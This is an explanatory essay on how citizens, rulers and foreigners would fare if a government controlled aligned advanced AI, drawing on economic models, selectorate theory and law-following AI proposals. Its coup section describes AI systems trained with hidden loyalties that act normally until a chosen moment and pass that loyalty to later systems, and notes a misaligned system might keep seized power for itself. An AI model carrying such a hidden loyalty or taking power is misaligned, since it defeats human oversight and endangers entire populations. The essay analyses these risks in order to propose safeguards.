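# Who Benefits When a Government Controls Aligned Advanced AI

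## What it means for a state to control an aligned system

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its controller intends. Much AI safety research aims at this property, because a very capable system with aims of its own could do great damage. Even if that research succeeds, the controller may be a government, and whether the people living under that government would fare well is still an open political question. Answering it requires economics, law and political theory as much as computer science.

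Suppose a government has a system that can do most of the work of its tax office, police and army, and that carries out every order as the government meant it. The tax office catches more evaders. The police solve more crimes, and they can also read every message the opposition sends. The army needs fewer recruits. The finance minister can spend the extra tax revenue on hospitals or on the palace guard, and the system serves either purpose equally well. Who ends up better off therefore depends on who gives the orders, what limits those orders, and what would have happened if someone else had controlled the system.

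### Orders, law and the interests of the population

The narrow sense of alignment comes from AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano means this as a claim about motive, so a human assistant who tries hard to do what an employer wants is aligned with the employer, even if the assistant sometimes misjudges what that is. The definition above adds "reliably", which also requires enough competence that the trying usually succeeds. A system that faithfully serves a cruel ruler is aligned under both definitions, because neither requires that what H wants be good.

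People have also used "aligned" in other senses. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes systems that follow a person's literal instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those shown by behaviour), informed preferences, interests, or moral values. Following instructions literally can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for. Intentions are a better target, but a person can intend something foolish or harmful to others, and Gabriel concludes that there may be reason to limit the role of intentions however well a system follows them. His discussion deals mainly with one person and one machine, whereas in a state the person who gives an order is usually not the one who lives with the result.

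For a government's system the choice comes down to three targets: the orders of an office-holder, the law, and the interests of the population. On most days they agree. These invented orders from a minister pull them apart:

| The minister's order | A system aligned to the minister | A system aligned to the law | A system aligned to the population's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the minister's critics for tax audits | Carries it out | Refuses | Refuses |
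| Enforce a valid statute that closes public hospitals to pay for officials' bonuses | Carries it out | Carries it out | Refuses |
| Hand out an effective medicine in an epidemic before the approval that a statute requires | Carries it out | Refuses | Carries it out |

The audit case follows an example in O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. The two legal scholars use the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to their principals and have no built-in legal limits. A human official who receives an unlawful order has reason to fear prosecution, and a soldier has a legal duty to refuse it, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Biased audits might also leave no record of a conscious decision for the victims to challenge in court. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want any AI agent that exercises the state's coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution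 or imprisonment, to refuse orders that break a core set of laws.

Law has advantages as a target for alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that democracies make law through public and accountable procedures, whereas today's AI systems are mostly trained on policies that the developers write themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that law, unlike morality, has a short list of authoritative sources and settled ways of resolving disputes about its meaning.

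*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the question of whether a system aligned to law should follow its letter or its spirit. To follow the spirit, the system must work out what a rule is for and act on that purpose, which brings back the problem of choosing values that the appeal to law was meant to avoid. A ruler with a compliant legislature can also change the law. Anthropic acknowledges in its published guidance for its AI model, Claude, that laws could change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely. Alignment to law therefore protects citizens about as well as the courts and legislature behind the law do, and Kolt and colleagues themselves present it as a lower bound.

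The population's interests seem like the best target for alignment, but they are the hardest to specify because they conflict, and somebody has to decide whose count for more. Gabriel also notes that an act can serve a society's collective interest and still be wrong, such as punishing an innocent scapegoat to avert violence. An official who says the state's system serves the people has already made these choices for them.

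### Who in the state gives the orders

The controller of a system is the person or body whose instructions the system follows when instructions conflict. AI companies already rank sources of instructions in their products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives a level of authority to each instruction, whether it comes from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, or users. A ministry that rents a model on ordinary terms uses the system but does not control it, because it is one more customer in a ranking that the company wrote.

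State control is a government's power to decide how a system is used, whether through ownership, command, contract or law. But a government is made up of many bodies, such as a president, a defence ministry, a tax agency and a legislature. Each may control some of the system's instructions, and they may want different things. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that a body in control can contain smaller bodies with their own goals, and that whether someone has control always depends on who is meant and at what level. For example, a president may set the goal of reducing tax evasion while the tax agency decides whom to audit. On this account, a government can fully control its systems even if its citizens have lost control of the government.

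Recent arrangements in the United States show how divided control can be within a state. Four officials lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The Department of Justice has its own task force, partly to keep the department's components from interfering with each other on AI cases, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Congress could also take a share of control. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that it fund government AI agents only if the executive first proves, by a specified test, that they follow the law. They leave open whether this condition would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. Until a court decided, Congress and the president could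 both claim final authority over the same system.

Who has final say over an aligned system matters because rulers have so far needed other people. Citizen leverage is what citizens can withhold from rulers: work, taxes, military service, obedience and votes. Anthropic points out that, historically, people trying to seize or entrench power illegitimately needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and that enough of them could stop the attempt by refusing. An aligned system can replace much of what citizens provide at once by doing the work, earning income in place of taxes, and filling the roles of soldiers and clerks. It cannot replace votes, but votes bind a ruler only while somebody can enforce the result.

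Anthropic asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. A model that behaved this way would, by design, be less than fully aligned with its controller in Christiano's narrow sense. Some protection for citizens may have to come from such refusals, and a government that wants a dependable tool has a reason to remove them.

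### Forms of state control

People usually picture state control as ownership, of which outright seizure is the most extreme form. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation tends to begin with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders, export controls and security vetoes. These measures differ a good deal in what they give a government. A small non-voting stake, for example, brings revenue but no say over the system. It can even weaken regulatory control, because a state that is also the company's shareholder and customer has a reason to go easy on it.

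Military command gives the state tighter control, because the system runs inside the armed forces and officers can give it orders without going through a company employee. Under a procurement contract, the government gets only the uses the contract allows. The supplier can in principle decline the next contract, though its freedom to do so depends on how much of its income comes from the state. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with space launch, where the US government licensed private companies and was also the dominant customer for the early commercial ventures. It predicts the same result for AI, with the state controlling strategic uses without owning the underlying science.

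Licensing, in the broad sense of legal permission, lets a government decide who may train, sell or export a system. It can give a government almost as much control as ownership. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that a government which monopolised them could in effect ban large training runs outside its own project without nationalising any company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder version, in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would get priority access to the most advanced chips, and perhaps at some point exclusive access.

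A government can also use informal pressure, such as a telephone call, a hint of an investigation or the promise of a favour. This may get it the same use of a system as a statute would, but the difference for citizens is large. A statute is public and a court can strike it down, and even a secret contract has a text, but a telephone call gives a court very little to review.

### Compared with what

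Whether state control is good for citizens depends on the alternative, and there are three. Companies might control the strongest systems. Many people and organisations might hold them, for instance because developers publish the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with suitable hardware run a model. Or humans might lose control of them, so that a system pursues aims that no one can correct.

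*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* claims that a state-led project would have better protection from foreign spies, higher safety standards and more legitimacy than company projects. It also acknowledges that there would be more bureaucracy and that the number of leading projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. These drawbacks are more worrying because, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out, the police and civil courts can act when a private person misuses an AI system, but legal immunities protect the government and its agents from liability even for some unlawful acts. Citizens can discipline a state only through courts, elections and their own leverage, which the AI system may weaken.

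Wide distribution keeps any one body from holding all the power, but it also gives criminals and hostile states the same tools. It is hard to undo because, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes, weights can spread around the world within hours.

A little arithmetic shows why alignment can be good for citizens against one alternative and settle nothing about the others. Let *s* stand for how well an ordinary citizen fares under a state with an aligned system, *c* for the same under a company, and *u* for how the citizen fares if nobody controls the system. If a state project produces an aligned system with probability *p*, and a company with probability *q*, the citizen can expect

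state: *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *u*

company: *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

Better alignment research raises *p*, which helps the citizen whenever *s* is greater than *u*. If *u* is a catastrophe, even a fairly bad government meets that condition. The choice between state and company also depends on *c* and on how likely each is to succeed at alignment. For example, with the invented values *u* = 0, *s* = 50 and *c* = 70, the company treats people better. But if the state succeeds nine times in ten and the company six times in ten, the expected value is 45 under the state and 42 under the company. If the company's chance rises to seven in ten, its expected value is 49, and it becomes the better choice. People who fear misalignment most, and who think governments are more careful, can thus favour state control while expecting worse treatment from it. For people who think alignment is likely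 in either case, the choice depends almost entirely on how the state and the company would treat them.

The sum assumes that an unaligned system is powerful and in use. But a system may be so unreliable that the ruler leaves it switched off and keeps paying soldiers and seeking taxpayers' support. In that case, solving alignment could leave citizens worse off, because it would let the ruler replace them with the system.

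### Who benefits, and in what

Three groups have different interests. Rulers hold the offices that direct the state. Ordinary citizens hold no office in the state and no large stake in AI companies. Foreigners are affected by another state's system but cannot vote in that state or withhold taxes from it.

Benefit covers at least four goods. Income includes wages, public services and any payments from the state. Safety means protection from crime, war and accidents, including AI accidents. Liberty is freedom from surveillance and arbitrary punishment, and political voice is the power to change who governs and how. One of these can increase while another decreases. For example, a citizen who receives a generous payment from the state's AI revenue but has no effective vote is richer than before, but the ruler can stop the payments at any time.

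Asking people whether they are content would not settle the matter. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have long lived with deprivation can come to accept it and want less. A population that lost its liberty a generation ago might report few complaints.

The first issue for foreigners is access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes frontier AI as a national strategic asset that countries without leading laboratories depend on, and export controls as one way a government can withdraw it. The law also gives foreigners less protection. Kolt and colleagues list several options for which jurisdiction's law a system should follow, including where it operates, where its servers are and where the people it affects live. If a state chose its own law for a system operating abroad, the people there could have no protection from their own country's law.

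As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems can carry out long computer tasks and break into networks with little human help. But nobody can yet make them dependably aligned, and no government has one that could replace most of its officials, soldiers and taxpayers. Evidence about how citizens would fare under such a system is therefore indirect. It comes from governments funded by oil instead of taxes, mathematical models of rivalry, tests in which researchers give present-day models unlawful orders, and the terms on which governments now use AI. Each of these resembles the imagined case only in part. For example, oil money frees a ruler from relying on taxpayers, but the ruler still has to hire police.

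## Economic theory: why a government would share the gains

A government with a large income from AI could afford to make its citizens rich, but its rulers would still need a reason to do so. Economists and political scientists have long studied why rulers spend money on citizens. Citizens pay taxes and can help a ruler keep or lose office, and some rulers care how citizens live. An aligned AI system could take away much of citizens' leverage while leaving a ruler's concern for them about the same. Forecasts therefore differ widely depending on which motives they assume.

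### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from what states and companies now get out of people, which gives them selfish reasons to do much of what would otherwise depend on kindness. A government cannot have an economy or an army without its population, so it gains by educating people and leaving them free enough to work and think productively. A company that needs rare skills has to pay for them.

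AI that can do people's jobs removes this reason. In Drago and Laine's account, the change begins in offices. They imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy a system that does any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better, for $10,000 a year. The firm stops hiring juniors. When better systems arrive, it lays off more senior staff too, because otherwise a competitor that did so would undercut it. Once this has spread through the economy, production depends on capital, natural resources and control over AI. The state is then funded by AI income, meaning revenue from AI systems that does not depend on citizens' work, so building a new school no longer increases its revenue.

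The phrase "intelligence curse" adapts "resource curse", the economists' name for the poor record of many rentier states. These states get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Historical data on how oil states treat their people are more mixed than the name suggests.

This argument doesn't assume that anyone is malicious or that any AI disobeys. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about states in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that AI systems, if a state controls them successfully, don't build rival power bases, take bribes or challenge orders out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive replacements for human officials. On this argument, better alignment would speed up that replacement.

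A lot depends on how strongly incentives shape a society. Drago and Laine grant that culture and institutions are very slow to change, but they think material incentives win in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed almost all societies towards hierarchy, while industry rewarded states that had efficient markets, educated workers and a fair amount of freedom. They also borrow an example from McInnes and colleagues' work on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm massed infantry, and inequality fell. These cases make it believable that incentives shape societies in the long run, but they are a poor guide to how quickly, since the changes took many generations and labour-replacing AI might arrive within one.

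### A ruler who counts only revenue

An invented example makes the argument exact. A ruler spends an amount *g* on schools, clinics and courts. Citizens become more productive as a result and pay *b*√*g* in tax. The square root means that each further unit of spending brings in less than the one before, and *b* measures how much tax the state can get from citizens by investing in them. The ruler also has an AI income *Y*, which arrives whatever happens to the citizens. After paying for the services, the ruler keeps

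*Y* + *b*√*g* − *g*

It makes sense to raise *g* as long as one more unit of spending brings back more than one unit of tax. The extra tax from a little more spending is *b*/(2√*g*). This equals 1 when √*g* = *b*/2, so the best choice is

*g* = *b*²/4

With *b* = 20, the ruler spends 100 on citizens and collects 200 in tax, for a net gain of 100. If automation cuts *b* to 2, the ruler spends 1 and collects 2. A tenfold fall in *b* therefore cuts spending on citizens a hundredfold. The ruler's AI income, *Y*, does not affect this choice. With *b* at 2, a ruler with an AI income of a million spends 1 on citizens, the same as a ruler with none.

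The result comes from the assumption that the ruler values citizens only for the tax they pay. Even so, this selfish ruler provides 100 units of services when *b* is high. *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu 2005) develops a fuller model of this kind, in which a self-interested ruler diverts resources for personal consumption but can also invest in socially productive public goods. An excessively strong ruler in that model taxes so heavily that economic activity suffers. Today that damage reduces the ruler's own revenue, which gives the ruler some reason to hold back, but it would hardly affect a ruler living on AI income.

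### Whether human work keeps its value

The example assumed that *b* falls. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research book, gives a way to check that assumption. He models wages under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power (compute) into every kind of work that people do. In his model, compute is scarce at any moment but grows without limit.

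He divides work into two kinds. Growth would stall without bottleneck work, which he says likely includes food, energy, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality and judging court cases as examples. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work to people because automating it isn't worth the compute.

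If all work is bottleneck work, total output then becomes a simple sum:

output = *A* × (compute + human work, measured in the compute needed to replicate it)

Here *A* is the output that one unit of compute yields. The formula also gives the wage. If replicating an accountant takes $30,000 of compute a year (an invented figure), an accountant can earn at most $30,000. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replicate them, since otherwise employers would automate those jobs too.

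Labour's share of income is human work divided by the sum in the bracket. Human work stays roughly constant while compute keeps growing, so the share converges to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which puts eight billion brains below 10²⁸, and that the economy's compute could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run.

Wages need not fall even if labor's share of income vanishes. Restrepo proves that total wages under AGI are at least as high as before it. If a small group of workers left the AGI economy and went on producing in the old way, they would earn the old wage. Competitive markets already maximize total output, so their leaving could not raise it. The wage they gave up in the AGI economy must therefore be at least as high as the old wage.

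The proof needs compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If the group also needs land or energy, it has to bid for them against the AI economy, and the proof no longer holds. Drago and Laine cite an analysis by Matthew Barnett in which owners of fixed inputs such as land capture a growing share of output and wages can drop below subsistence, because people, unlike machines, need food. Restrepo replies in part that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. The proof also assumes competitive markets, and a market in which the state owned most of the compute would not be competitive. Even total wages that stay at or above their pre-AGI level do not guarantee each worker's pay. If compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as an algorithm for it exists, people whose last remaining task is automated take a sudden pay cut.

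Suppose Restrepo's result still holds. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US income at around 60%. If output rises a hundredfold and total wages stay the same, that share drops to 0.6%, but a government that taxes wages at an unchanged rate collects the same amount from them. In the worked example, *b* may still be 20, in which case the selfish ruler still spends 100 on citizens. A collapsing labour share is therefore not enough on its own to show that the government would abandon schools.

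A better use for the money could supply that step. Suppose that the ruler has a limited budget and that every unit spent on chips returns 10. The ruler then spends on citizens only until the return on the next unit falls to 10, which happens where *b*/(2√*g*) = 10. If *b* is still 20, *g* is 1, the same as when automation had sharply reduced the tax citizens could pay. In Restrepo's model, output rises in proportion to compute, so additional chips always keep earning a return. In practice, factories and power stations limit how many chips a state can buy and run in a year, so a rich state might buy all it can and still find schools worth funding. The intelligence curse therefore requires either a real fall in what citizens can produce or a lasting supply of better investments.

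### The people a ruler cannot do without

Governments depend on their citizens for more than tax. Kulveit and colleagues contrast open forms of influence, such as voting, with the influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. They think this second kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it. For instance, a government that draws its soldiers from the population cannot safely do that population too much harm. AI could take over drafting and interpreting laws, and might make them so complicated that people could no longer use them to defend themselves.

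In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, life could look pleasant because crime and petty corruption fall, services improve and elections continue, but citizens would gradually lose the ability to change anything important. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to keep basic freedom or even meet basic needs.

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) link the quality of public policy to the number of supporters a leader needs. Their selectorate theory describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is the pool of people from whom a leader can draw support, and the winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate that keeps the leader in power. In a directly elected presidency, *S* is nearly all adults and *W* is half of them. In a British-style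 parliamentary system, a leader needs half the voters in half the districts, so *W* is a quarter of *S*. In a military junta, *W* may be a few dozen officers.

Leaders reward the coalition with private goods, which only its members get, or with public goods, which everyone gets. Which works better depends on the size of *W*. Suppose a ruler can spend a budget of one million either on cash for supporters or on clean water worth 50 to each inhabitant. With 100 essential supporters, each could get 10,000 in cash, so they would prefer the cash. With 100,000, each would get only 10, so they would prefer the water. People outside the coalition would then get clean water too, because the ruler needed so many supporters.

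A small coalition drawn from a large pool is also very loyal. A challenger can promise its members more money today, but once in office may replace them with closer allies from the many people available. Members know this, so they stay with the current ruler, who can then keep part of the budget that would otherwise go to rewarding them. Leaders therefore prefer a small coalition (*W*) and a large pool (*S*), while people outside the coalition want *W* to grow.

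The version of the theory closest to the AI case deals with revenue. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010) examine how leaders respond to the threat of revolution. A leader can placate people with more public goods, or can cut back "coordination goods" such as a free press, open information and freedom of assembly, which rebels need to organise. These goods also help people trade and work, so cutting them shrinks the economy and tax receipts. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that this loss is usually too great for leaders who depend on taxes. Leaders with "labor-free resources", such as oil or foreign aid, can suppress coordination goods with little damage to their revenue, and those with small coalitions generally do best by suppressing them.

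AI income fits that description at least as well as oil income does. Aligned AI might go further than oil by reducing *W* itself, because a ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers and police would have fewer generals and police chiefs to satisfy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith did not write about AI, so this is a small extension of their theory.

The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than the original tests suggested. Clarke and Stone (2008) re-examined the main tests in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated, at about 0.8, so a fair test has to separate their effects. The original tests controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not explain, which credited coalition size with any effect the two shared. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy itself, 33 of 70 coefficients lost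 statistical significance or changed sign. The original analysis estimated that life expectancy was almost 13.5 years higher under the largest coalitions than under the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this estimate was more than four times too large.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who developed the theory, accepted the criticism of their technique but not the conclusion that coalition size fails to predict policy. Their 2022 paper, *A new indicator of coalition size*, introduces a new measure and tests it against eight standard indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The test would be more persuasive if other researchers had run it.

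Few people doubt that rulers who answer to many treat the public better than rulers who answer to few, but the dispute over why matters for AI. If the public's protection comes from the number of supporters a ruler needs, then replacing officials and soldiers with machines is dangerous even in a country that keeps holding elections. If it comes more from democratic institutions and habits, the danger to such a country is less immediate.

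### Concessions under threat of revolt

People outside the coalition can also influence a ruler because they might overthrow the whole arrangement. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use this threat to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. A frightened elite could have paid the poor off, but the poor knew that a payment made during a crisis didn't guarantee another once the crisis had passed. Voting rights change who will decide future policy, so they act as a commitment to keep redistributing.

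Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* supports this account with the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, which were followed by reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. It also acknowledges that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) records that Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the first proposition of the formal model. So the exact conditions under which an elite gives way are less settled than the general account.

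AI could reduce what a ruler has to concede to citizens by making revolt less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful revolt would bring citizens 100, that it has a one in four chance of succeeding, and that they lose 5 by trying, whatever the outcome. Revolt is then worth 20 to them (a quarter of 100, less 5), and a ruler who wants peace has to concede at least that much. If automated surveillance and policing cut the chance to one in twenty, revolt is worth nothing to them (a twentieth of 100, less 5), and the ruler no longer has to concede anything to keep the peace.

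But AI also makes control of the state more valuable. If it is now worth 10,000, a one-in-twenty chance of seizing it is worth 495 after costs, far more than before. The ruler can stop making concessions only once the chance of success falls below one in 2,000. AI will probably make revolt harder, as writers on this subject usually stress, but rulers will concede less only if the chance of success falls faster than the value of control rises.

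Citizens may have more leverage for a while if AI causes mass unemployment before the police and army are automated. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, point out that the threat of revolution is most serious when people have little to lose by it, as in a recession. Mass unemployment would have the same effect, and citizens would be unusually willing to revolt while the state still relied on humans to stop them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues for legislating before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens.

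Citizens may later lose what they win in that period. Drago and Laine object that a regime that buys off its people after a threat of revolt can always return to repression. Acemoglu and Robinson's solution to this problem was the vote, which is harder to take back than a payment, but it may become easier to take back once revolt is hopeless.

### Why a small amount of concern might be enough

So far we have assumed that the ruler cares nothing for citizens. According to the abundance reply to the intelligence curse, citizens will do well even if the ruler cares about them only slightly, because there will be so much to share.

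Here is a second invented example. A ruler divides an AI income *Y* between citizens, who get *x*, and the ruler's own purposes, which get the rest. Utility, the economist's measure of satisfaction, is logarithmic, which means that going from 1 to 2 adds as much satisfaction as going from a million to two million. The ruler gives citizens' welfare a weight of 1% and everything else 99%, and so maximises

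0.99 × log(*Y* − *x*) + 0.01 × log(*x*)

At the best split, one more unit does equal good on either side, so 0.99/(*Y* − *x*) = 0.01/*x*, and therefore

*x* = 0.01 × *Y*

If AI income is 100 times today's national income and citizens receive 1% of it, their share equals all of today's national income. A ruler who cares little about citizens and keeps the other 99% could therefore leave them about as well off as they are now, without their having to work.

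This result assumes that the ruler gives some weight to citizens and that the ruler's utility is logarithmic, which means the ruler's desire for more personal spending falls quickly as that spending rises. The next table shows what citizens receive, as a percentage of today's national income, when either assumption changes. In the square-root rows, utility grows with the square root of spending, so the desire for more falls more slowly and remains stronger in a very rich ruler.

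| Weight on citizens | Utility | AI income 10 times today's national income | AI income 100 times today's national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Logarithmic | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01% | Logarithmic | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | Square root | 0.1% | 1% |
| None | Either | 0% | 0% |

Changing the curve hurts citizens as much as cutting the ruler's concern for them to a hundredth. Which curve is realistic depends on what the ruler wants. A ruler who wants luxury will soon have enough of it, but one who wants to stay ahead of a rival state may have a use for every additional unit of resources. Drago and Laine answer the abundance argument by saying that greed and competitive pressure have no natural stopping point, and that geopolitical tension has risen in the richest period in history.

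Citizens could still be vulnerable even if the government shares the gains. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so the same income might buy plenty of entertainment but much less housing. They also point out that the state gains economic leverage over citizens who depend on it for their income. A worker who loses a job because of their politics can look for another, but a government that pays everybody can take away a person's whole income.

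Still, the abundance argument weakens any claim that ordinary people will certainly end up destitute. A ruler with logarithmic utility and a 1% concern for others is only slightly altruistic, and many actual rulers have probably cared more than that. The argument is much weaker for liberty and political voice, because granting them requires a ruler to share control, and more AI income does not make control less scarce.

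### Elections, successors and citizens' own AI

In selectorate theory, a ruler who faces real elections has reason to share the gains from AI even without caring about anyone. A president who needs the support of half the voters cannot keep it with private favours, so AI income mostly goes to public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe the resource curse as a problem of resource-rich countries that are not democracies. The theory behind the intelligence curse therefore gives a fairly hopeful answer for established democracies. Drago and Laine partly agree, and say that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

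The answer holds only while the winning coalition (*W*) stays large, and leaders would prefer a smaller one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that leaders often restrict press freedom and free assembly before the coalition shrinks. The prospect of losing tax revenue is one thing that now discourages them from imposing those restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about democracies, where AI would leave leaders with less to lose by rolling back civil liberties. If the state stops needing citizens' taxes, leaders have one less reason to tolerate elections, even if citizens can still vote. How well courts, legislatures and armed forces could stop such a leader is a question for political theory more than economics.

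Some people hope instead for a good ruler whose overwhelming power would remove the pressure of competition and leave room for generosity. Drago and Laine object that if the ruler turns out to be corrupt, or a later transfer of power goes wrong, nobody can do anything about it. Succession matters so much in the abundance example because the citizens' whole income depends on the weight that one person gives them. If each new ruler has a nine-in-ten chance of caring as much as the last, the chance that ten in a row do is about 35%. Competition may also remove generous rulers if generosity weakens the state against its rivals. But a burden of 1% of income is small, so it would matter only if the rivalry were very close.

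Citizens might also have AI of their own. Drago and Laine want developers to build systems that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and in the longer run to align AI directly to individual users. People with capable assistants may produce more, which would raise *b*. They may also understand government decisions better and organise more easily, which would make their threat to revolt or vote the government out more credible. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace labour before tools for large-scale coordination arrive, so they do not expect those tools to solve the problem alone.

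A personal AI system that helps people find information and act together is a coordination good in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's sense. Because the system also makes citizens more productive, a government that relies on taxes would lose revenue by restricting it, while one that relies on AI income would lose little. If the latter government also controlled the chips the system ran on, it would have the means to restrict it.

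## Political theory: whether checks on rulers survive

A constitution limits a ruler only if people act on it. Police officers have to stop carrying out an order when a court declares it illegal, and palace guards have to let the winner in when a president loses an election. Even a ruler with enough income from AI to ignore taxpayers needs the obedience of police and guards until machines can replace them.

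### The people who carry out orders

*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) calls soldiers and government staff "implicit guardrails", because they restrain a ruler even where no law gives them that job. Staff who obey an illegal instruction can still tell the public about it. A commander who wants to stage a coup needs troops who will fire on civilians, and Fisher believes most soldiers never would. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds that ordinary workers can make a coup less rewarding by resisting, because the economy depends on them.

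Military commanders can check a ruler by refusing orders, and this protection comes partly from how many commanders the ruler needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president needs 20 commanders for a coup, that each has a 10% chance of refusing, and that one refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is about 12% (0.9²⁰). That chance rises to 59% if machines that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, and to 100% if they replace all 20.

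One refusal is seldom enough, and people watch what others do before deciding. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, and the army went in without him. Governments have found people to carry out many massacres, so Fisher is probably too optimistic about soldiers. But the argument requires only that rulers have sometimes held back because they weren't sure soldiers would obey.

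Copies of a single AI model have the same training, so they tend to respond to the same order in the same way. If a ruler ordered an army of them to help with a coup, they would probably all refuse, leaving the ruler with no army, or all comply, with no officer dissenting. In a human army, the outcome depends on thousands of people who each decide whether to obey. With AI, whoever trains the model largely decides this in advance, which is why researchers now test whether models refuse unlawful orders.

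### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. The plotters might be a head of government, military officers or the executives of an AI company. The report identifies three risk factors and proposes a safeguard for each.

AI systems that do the state's work may be loyal to a single leader, whether secretly or openly. A president could announce that government systems must follow presidential instructions. This would sound like an ordinary chain of command, but the president could then order the systems to ignore an election result. The proposed safeguard is to write rules into the systems' specifications and the government's contracts that require the systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup.

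Another risk is hidden loyalty. Someone who helps build an AI system could train it to behave normally until a chosen moment and then serve that person. The armed forces might use it for years without noticing. If its developer also used it to build later systems, it could pass its loyalty on to those systems. The plotter wouldn't need to corrupt the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. The safeguards are independent audits of systems and their training, and security that stops any one insider from altering a model unnoticed. But an audit could miss a hidden loyalty, because nobody yet has a reliable way to establish what a large model is loyal to.

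The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A group with sole access to the strongest system can use it to plan, break into networks and design weapons, while everyone who might stop it has only weaker systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent bodies to have access to the same capabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them starts before AI progress speeds up. That makes sense, since a government that knows it is ahead has little reason to sign such an agreement. Rivalry between states also discourages sharing, because it encourages each to keep its best systems secret.

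These safeguards depend on one another. A rule against coups does nothing if the system is secretly loyal to somebody else, and auditors are a poor check on a president they work for.

An imperfectly aligned system would also be dangerous for the plotters. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. Better alignment would therefore remove one reason for a cautious plotter to wait.

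### Dickens's argument that democracy ends by default

Michael Dickens is more pessimistic. In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably bring dictatorship even if it were aligned. By liberal democracy he means the rule of law, limits on government power, and citizens who can vote. The argument goes roughly as follows:

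1. Liberal democracy relies on a balance of power in which no individual bad actor can do too much damage.
2. Whoever controls an aligned superintelligence can defeat any opposition.
3. So nobody else can force the controller to give up power or respect people's rights.
4. Liberal democracy then survives only if the controller allows it to.
5. By default, the outcome is in effect a global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built the system.

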